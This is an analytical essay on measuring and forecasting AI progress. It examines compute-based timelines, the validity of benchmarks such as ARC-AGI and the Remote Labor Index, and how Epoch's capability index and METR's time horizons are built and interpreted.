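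The expected growth rate is less certain than Alexander's comparison suggests. Crox puts growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying Cotra's trends after 2025 gives the same figure. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall if the expected rate was 3.6-fold a year, and a little under 60% if it was 2.5-fold.

Cotra's forecast of spending may turn out to be a second error. Alexander thinks it was close, but she assumed growth of about 40% a year after 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include experiments and serving customers as well as training, so they don't show the cost of the largest training run.

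The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, 11 orders of magnitude higher. The largest training run would reach that anchor around 2040 if compute grew 3.6-fold a year, or around 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold.

Alexander writes that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030. By Crox's own account, he also lowered the model's threshold. New growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000, then moved the date to late 2028. After Crox allowed for slower growth in spending and research staff, his scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

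The corrected model changes both the growth rate and the threshold. He chose the lower threshold by assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he conceded that this assumption is hard to support with evidence.

### One wrong number or one free number

Alexander thinks Cotra picked the right quantity but misjudged one input. Compute kept growing, models kept improving with it, and he sees no change since 2020 as large as the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected. He considers the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 a smaller change. His critics answer that reasoning models changed how performance depends on training compute, and that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

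The new date is weak evidence for Alexander's view. When he says that 2030 matches "the current vibes", he is comparing one forecast with others. Many forecasters watch the same trends, so they could agree even if the threshold were wrong.

A competing interpretation is that algorithmic progress is so uncertain that it could account for almost any error in a forecast. Epoch AI's 80% range for the yearly gain from algorithmic progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold. Grok 4 is the largest training run Epoch AI lists, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The next table uses rates from that range to convert Grok 4's compute into the equivalent amount with 2020 algorithms, allowing for five years of progress. The last column assumes that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3.

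| Yearly gain from algorithms | Grok 4's effective compute (FLOP) | Anchor medians it had passed | Largest run reaches the medium-horizon anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 × 10²⁸ | Lifetime | 2033 |
| 3-fold | 10²⁹ | Lifetime | 2031 |
| 10-fold | 5 × 10³¹ | Lifetime | 2027 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10³⁵ | Lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon | 2025 |

A forecaster can explain an early arrival of transformative AI by saying that algorithms improved faster than expected, and a late one by saying that they improved more slowly or that one of the higher anchors was correct. Some critics suspect that social pressure would have kept Cotra's original date near 2050 whatever the evidence on algorithms, because she could have adjusted other inputs to compensate. That is hard to test, but she did have little evidence on algorithms, since she knew of only two papers that tried to measure their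 progress systematically.

Future results could distinguish between the two readings if forecasters fix their numbers in advance. They could record Cotra's weights and a rate of algorithmic progress measured by training old and new methods side by side. Her weights put roughly 70% of the probability below 10³⁷ FLOP. If effective compute passed that point and no transformative AI followed, that would count heavily against the anchors. If forecasters then lowered the rate to save the anchors, that would support the charge that the rate is a free parameter.

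Checking intermediate milestones would give an answer sooner. In Davidson's model, going from automating 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude of effective compute, and reaching 100% takes four more. In Crox's central scenario, AI does at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. Researchers could check each year how many tasks on a fixed list AI can do. Milestones arriving at the predicted spacing would support the mapping from compute to capability. If the starting share in Crox or a successor has to be re-estimated every year to keep the forecast on track, the model is being fitted to events rather than predicting them.

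Researchers could investigate Yudkowsky's question about old methods by giving an older design enough extra compute to match a newer one's effective compute. If the older design still performed much worse on a wide range of tasks, the knowledge behind the newer design would do more than reduce the amount of compute needed.

The Direct Approach is the easiest to test because it makes a prediction about every model. Experimenters could give experts passages by people and by a model trained only to imitate text, and record how much the experts read before they can tell which is which. That would replace the polled slowdown of 53 with a measured one. Experimenters could then use the formula to predict, from a larger model's loss alone, how much text the same experts would need. If the experts needed much more or much less than predicted, forecasters would have no reason to trust the formula at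 10³² FLOP.

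## Scores on single benchmarks

Forecasters who doubt every estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI can instead track what AI systems do. Testers can score any system they have access to, including the many closed models whose developers publish no compute figures. Scores can also reveal plateaus and jumps in performance that a plot of training compute would not show. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) note in *ARC-AGI-2* that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best scores on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, stayed around 34%. At the end of 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at a cost of about $200 per task, and 88% at about $20,000 per task.

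Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than compute because forecasters can't project them from budgets and chip prices. Forecasters also have to show what the scores measure.

### From a score to general intelligence

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait its designers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, as a worked example. Anyone who treats a high GSM8K score as a sign of general intelligence infers that the model reasoned its way to the answers instead of recalling them, and that a system that reasons well about school maths also reasons well about other things.

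Researchers can check that a score reflects a skill by testing the model on new questions of the same kind. To check that the skill reflects general intelligence, they have to show that it predicts performance on very different tasks. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths, but want more clarity from people who extend the result to claims about logical reasoning.

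They also reviewed how well benchmark designers support such inferences. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences up to 2024, they selected 445 that introduced language-model benchmarks, and 29 experts coded them. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More than a quarter relied at least partly on questions that were easy to obtain, which can make scores misleading. For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to calculate with, so a good score on it doesn't predict performance with harder numbers.

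Most papers had a single reviewer, and when two experts coded the same 46 papers separately, they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so its percentages describe academic practice and may not apply to the tests that forecasters cite most.

### How ARC-AGI tries to isolate intelligence

The ARC-AGI series is a good case for testing both inferences because Chollet designed it to measure general intelligence, which he defines as efficiency at learning new skills. Such a test has to remove the advantage of knowledge and practice. In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, and the rules draw only on basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

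ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines several rules in one task. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests.

| Test | Released | Early AI score | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (best 2020 competition entry) | 98.5% |
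| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% with an adapted setup, 70.3% with the standard one |

ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency as well as success. According to the test's launch paper, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is, up to a cap:

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

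The designers squared the ratio of the baseline number of actions to the number a system takes, to separate near-human play from clumsy play. Squaring also changes how progress looks. If the baseline is 10 actions, successive models that need 100, 20 and 10 actions score 1%, 25% and 100%, while the plain ratio would give a steadier 10%, 50% and 100%.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, because the designers kept only games that met this standard. The figure therefore doesn't show how many games a typical person can solve. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

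### Floors and ceilings

A test can't separate systems if nearly all of its tasks are too hard or too easy for them. In May 2025, o3 and the smaller o3-mini both scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, although o3 had scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and o3-mini 34.5%. Chollet and colleagues generally don't treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as meaningful, because a few lucky pattern matches can produce them. So o3's score didn't show what fraction of the needed ability it had, or that it was no better than o3-mini. Forecasters also couldn't have used it to predict that a model would score 95.8% eighteen months later.

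ARC Prize's results page lists ten models released between June and November 2026 that scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Two of them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 35% and 100% respectively on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who plotted only ARC-AGI-1 would miss this difference and conclude that progress had stopped in June.

### Leaked questions and practice

A model's training text may include test questions and their answers. Bean and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, which suggests that such leaks had raised their scores on the original questions.

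Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully solve the problem. ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with the grids written as numbers and a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is ARC's colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, though it doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden tasks. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The model would then be familiar with this kind of task even if it had never seen the hidden ones, and its score would partly measure preparation, which Chollet had tried to exclude.

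Competition can tune systems to a test even if nobody intends it. The organisers of four ARC-AGI-1 contests reused the same 100 hidden tasks and disclosed about 10,000 scores on them. Each score gave entrants a hint about which changes worked on those tasks. Brute-force search also solved more tasks than the designers wanted. In 2020 the best single entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by searching through huge numbers of candidate programs. If more computing power can raise a score in this way, the score is poor evidence of efficient learning.

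These pressures shorten a benchmark's useful life. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that top models score close to the maximum.

### One model, two scores

To play an ARC-AGI-3 game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University built. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without it. The benchmark's designers concluded that scores achieved with a handcrafted harness mostly measure the ingenuity of the people who made it, and they excluded such scores from the official ranking.

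OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when two settings were changed. The standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of a long game. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material. It uses these settings in its ordinary products and did not design them for ARC. ARC Prize responded that using no provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

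GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize announced in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it would report both kinds of result. The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions by taking its own notes. The adapted harness shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Its conditions are arguably closer to those of the human testers, who could remember their recent thoughts.

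The choice of harness can change which model leads. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. With the standard harness, Astra scored 70.3% and Fable 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's November posts on the two models.

Mixing the setups also distorts trends. The same results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, with the standard harness, and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, with the adapted one. That is a rise of 92 points in under two months. With the standard harness for both, the rise is about 55 points, which is still large but more than a third smaller.

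### Paid work as a test

ARC-AGI's designers try to remove the effect of knowledge, but employers want knowledge too. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 completed freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which they judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

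In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Because this was close to the floor, the researchers also had evaluators compare agents with one another, which showed steady improvement that the success rate barely reflected. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The success rate had risen more than 16-fold in thirteen months, while the failure rate had fallen by only 40%. Neither figure measures how much more intelligent the agents had become.

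| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best listed score | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.95% | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | not listed | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% | 41.3% |

Fable completed about twice as many freelance projects as the other two models, a gap much too large to be due to chance on a set of this size. Yet the three are within two points of one another on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6 Astra is slightly ahead on both ARC tests. This is partly because all three are near the maximum score on ARC. Over a longer period the results are consistent, since the models of late 2026 beat those of 2025 on both the freelance projects and ARC.

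High ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence that these models can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, in games its developer had not seen. The lower scores on freelance work show that this ability isn't enough to finish most professional projects, which also require specialist knowledge, unusual file formats and many hours of work without a serious mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap at Epoch AI, where six models were tried on tasks from the institute's own work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

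Fable's score of 41% doesn't mean that it has 41% of a person's ability. The human standard in ARC-AGI-3 is the median performer among members of the public who finished the level. In the Remote Labor Index, it is the specialist who did the project, and no single person could match all 240 specialists in animation, engineering and other fields. A typical adult would probably score far below 41%. Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work, because the researchers left out projects that involve dealing with clients and work that evaluators couldn't easily check on a web page.

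### Passing by definition

If intelligence is defined as passing a certain test, calling a system that passes "intelligent" adds no information beyond the test result. The risk of this circularity is greatest when a single score becomes the headline. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize replied that saturating its test was not proof of AGI, because the test's games are closed and predictable in ways the real world isn't.

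The best defence is to define the target before choosing the test, and then treat the test as a sample that may be unrepresentative. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for systems that act with a high degree of independence and do better than people at most work of economic value. By that definition, GPT-6 Astra's 21% on freelance projects is more relevant than its 99.9% on puzzle games, and the lower score counts against Brockman's suggestion.

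A test's results can also surprise its designers, which would be impossible if the test's meaning were only a matter of definition. ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI systems even after those systems could finish the games, and later acknowledged that it had been wrong.

Circularity matters less when people care about the tasks themselves. A client who needs an architectural drawing can use the Remote Labor Index to judge whether an agent is likely to produce one, without deciding whether the agent is intelligent. Circularity matters again if the client infers from this that the agent can do other things.

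### When every solved test is replaced

The opposite complaint is that no score could ever show general intelligence if designers replace each test as soon as AI passes it. ARC's history gives this complaint some support. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) called generalisation on novel tasks "the essence of intelligence" and set a target of 85% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 preview passed 85% shortly afterwards, though outside the competition and at enormous cost, and a harder test followed within months. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target". In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether ARC-AGI-3's very low scores would matter little once models had better memories, since work on a fourth test had already begun.

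o3's result can't have prompted the designers to start work on ARC-AGI-2, because they began in late 2021, three years earlier, after finding faults such as tasks that brute force could solve. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, also describes each version as a response to limits revealed by progress on the previous one. Thermometers improved in the same way, as people replaced instruments that had known faults. Replacing a test only because a machine passed it would be different. Designers can show that they are replacing a test for its faults by publishing those faults before anyone passes it.

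ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, the series could end, because designers should eventually run out of tasks that people learn easily and AI doesn't. The time each test lasts is a rough sign of how close that point is. AI took five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, at most 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness. Developers may also have paid more attention to each new test, so the shrinking intervals don't measure ability alone.

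This answer works only if new tests stay easy for people. ARC Prize is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. Many people would do badly on a test of open-ended innovation, and nobody knows how to score a person on the kind of self-improvement meant here, so a system that failed either test might still match human general intelligence.

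## Combined capability indexes and task length

Forecasters can combine many benchmarks into a single index, or convert scores into a familiar unit, such as hours of work. An index makes sense only if the benchmarks measure much the same thing. To a large extent they do, since models that do well on one tend to do well on the others.

### A common factor

Charles Spearman reported this pattern in people in 1904. Pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed this to a general factor, which he called g. A common way to look for such a factor is to find the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers.

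In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reduced the standard benchmark scores of about 100 public language models to a few components. One component accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in scores, and three for about 97%. Within each family of models, the main component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though some families gained more ability than others from the same compute. The same year, Richard Ren and colleagues found a component that accounted for about 75% of the variation across several dozen models and also rose with compute. They used it to show that many benchmarks presented as tests of AI safety mostly tracked general capability.

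Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that different models also tend to succeed and fail on the same individual tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a common factor can come from many unrelated abilities instead of a single underlying one. Suppose people have 100 independent skills, and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 skills, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5. Every test correlates with every other, so the calculation finds a general factor even though there is no general ability.

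Money is an even more obvious shared cause of scores on AI benchmarks. A company with a larger budget can buy more chips, text, expert-written code and maths practice problems, so its models improve at many things at once even if it pays for each skill separately. Comparing models from different years strengthens the correlation between benchmark scores, because newer models are usually built with more of all these resources. If developers began to specialise, the correlation could weaken, and an index built on it would predict performance on new tasks less well.

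Some researchers think one number is not enough to describe AI ability. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second, smaller component that set Anthropic's Claude models apart, which he called "Claudiness". *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts people and AI models on the same scale but splits ability into four skills, because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that the claim that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities is inconsistent with the claim that their abilities are jagged, meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. It recommends defining abilities in advance instead of extracting them from whatever benchmarks are available.

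### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index, known as the ECI, grew out of the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, sets out the formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, α, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that point.

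For example, a benchmark might have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should then score 73%, because α × (C − D) is 0.1 × 10, or 1, and σ(1) is 0.73. Epoch AI does the reverse, calculating capabilities from known scores. A model that scores 88% on this benchmark must have a capability of about 160, 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty. With around 200 models and 50 benchmarks, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. This lets Epoch AI compare models that have taken different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

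The fit does not determine the scale's zero or units. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. An earlier version of the scale had GPT-5 at 2.7.

Thermometer makers also fixed two points by convention, but they still had to find out whether their fluid expanded evenly between those points. In the ECI, the assumed curve determines the spacing of the scale. The next table converts scores on the invented benchmark into capabilities twice, first with the S-curve and then with a straight line that matches it in the middle.

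| Score | Capability with the S-curve | Capability with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 130 | 130 |
| 50% | 140 | 140 |
| 73% | 150 | 150 |
| 88% | 160 | 156 |
| 95% | 169 | 159 |

A rise in score from 88% to 95% corresponds to a gain of nine points of capability with the S-curve and three with the straight line. Real scores give little reason to prefer either, because both fit about equally well. Lewis reports that Ho and colleagues tried both, and that the S-curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the line for 86.8%.

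Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem because it changes the fine detail more than the overall picture. He found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI values and their places in the ranking, so a graph of ranks looks much like a graph of the index. But ranks would be a very poor measure of the speed of progress. If a company made the same improvement through 100 small upgrades instead of one large one, the top rank would rise by 100 instead of one.

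On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is possibly twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This puzzled them, because many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump. They suggested that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change feel smaller, or that the scores for older models were too sparse to rely on. Lewis explains it more simply, arguing that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, so there is no reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions.

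### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon expresses difficulty in human working time instead of invented units. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out a shell script from four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. They measured time horizons in four steps:

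1. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted the tasks against the clock. The paper uses more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours. For 21 tasks without such attempts, researchers estimated the length.
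3. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked the results.
4. The researchers fitted an S-curve to each model's successes and failures.

The curve has almost the same formula as the ECI:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task and β is the slope. Fitting the formula gives h, the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. The formula doesn't include how long the model itself takes.

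Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. Its chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77%, on a 15-minute task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon, and 23% on a four-hour task, which is two doublings longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

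A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). Across the leading models of those years, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

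### How the figures changed in 2026

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, with 73 new ones, 15 removed and 53 changed. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The horizons changed too:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) |
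|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error. But the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. Costa found the same pattern in a comparison of the two versions. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and the new trend therefore measures a slightly different quantity.

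The new tasks soon became too easy for the models as well. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and few were left. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

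*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

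### One picture on two vertical axes

Plotted over time, progress on the ECI looks like a fairly straight line, while time horizons curve steeply upwards. People have used the first graph to argue that AI is improving steadily and the second to argue that its progress is accelerating.

Lewis argues that the ECI and METR graphs are essentially the same graph with different vertical axes. The ECI formula has C − D where METR's has log h − log t, so a model's capability in one corresponds to the *logarithm* of its horizon in the other. Suppose capability on some index rises by ten points a year, from 130 to 140, 150 and 160, and each ten-point rise triples the length of the tasks a model can do. A horizon of 1 hour then grows to 3, 9 and 27 hours. Capability rises in a straight line and the horizon rises exponentially, although both describe the same models solving the same tasks.

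Lewis checked this on METR's data. The logarithm of a model's time horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of tasks it completes, and each extra 6% of tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. Someone who counted completed tasks and exponentiated the total would get roughly the same graph as METR.

The choice of axis greatly changes how large each advance looks. Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the horizon, then Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress in AI. Lewis finds that implausible for a minor upgrade. On a logarithmic axis, Opus 4.6 gained 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, so the upgrade added about a tenth as much as the earlier progress. Both descriptions use the same horizons and dates, so we can't tell from those data which is right.

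Defenders of the exponential can say that METR measured human times independently and that nothing in its method forces the horizons to grow exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the fit never uses release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding, which they don't dispute. Lewis accepts this too, but he thinks the exponential may come from the human times. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need rises much faster than the difficulty. An adult might recall a multiplication fact in a second and need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question for maths PhD students, but most people would hesitate to call the PhD students a million times better at maths. Studies of test-taking also find that differences in ability tend to multiply or divide the time people take. If human time rises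 exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon.

Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal improvements in AI either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, and estimated how hard each task was for the systems as well as how long it took people. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By METR's figures, the horizon of leading models rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, a rise that covers most of the range where difficulty hardly changed. Some of that rapid growth may therefore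 have needed fairly little improvement in the models.

### Tests that follow the models

A deeper problem for both measures is that people choose benchmarks to suit the models of the day. Designers aim for the range where current models differ, so that scores don't bunch near zero or the maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that the designers of Humanity's Last Exam went further and kept only questions that the best models of the time got wrong.

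This can distort a trend even when every score is correct. Suppose models improve at a constant rate, but newer benchmarks separate them more sharply, so that a small improvement produces a large rise in score. Progress would seem to speed up. The ECI's formula is meant to correct for this by giving sharper benchmarks steeper slopes. But the correction assumes that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape, and Lewis finds that some real benchmarks fit this shape better than others. Lizka (2026) argues more generally, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, that looking for speed-ups in benchmark scores tells us nothing real unless the scores have natural units, which most don't.

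Lewis applies this to an acceleration that both graphs show in 2024. Developers introduced reasoning models that year, and benchmark designers introduced many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. METR's set has a similar break between its shortest tasks, which are single steps, and the rest, most of which require a series of steps. In a series, a small gain on each step greatly raises success on the whole task. Both graphs may therefore show the acceleration because of a similar distortion. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, since the data would look much the same if the models really had begun to improve faster.

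The seam can also produce odd results for a single model. When Lewis edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed, its time horizon fell by about 25%. Those failures had flattened the model's fitted curve, so it dropped to 50% success at a longer task length. METR could largely avoid this by fitting the same slope to all models, as one of its researchers has tried. Nguyen and Fithian found that the shared slope predicted unseen results better than METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures.

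On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The figure describes a real speed-up only if the index is an interval scale. If each recent point represented about half as much ability as an earlier one, nothing would have sped up. METR also warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

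Epoch AI is more confident in its index. According to Lewis, it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI, but holds that the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are. One reader replied to Lewis that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with his criticisms. Another thought Lewis had oversimplified temperature. Even in kelvins, cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, so the best scale depends on what someone wants to know.

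### Hours as a real unit

The time horizon measures tasks in hours of human work, which employers pay for, whereas a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian regard this link to paid work as the key idea behind the time horizon. It makes "twice as long" meaningful, since an AI that completes a two-hour task replaces twice as much paid work as one that completes a one-hour task. Epoch AI gave up that advantage so that it could combine many benchmarks whose tasks nobody has timed.

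Lewis agrees that hours are closer to economic value than index points are, but doubts that they track it closely. While the leading model's time horizon rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software developers found that AI made them anywhere from 20% slower to 20% faster, with many caveats. He thinks economic measures such as revenue are the least bad summary of AI's progress. A reader replied that Anthropic's revenue, if the trend continued, would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years, which shows that a trend can be unsafe to extend even when it is measured in a good unit.

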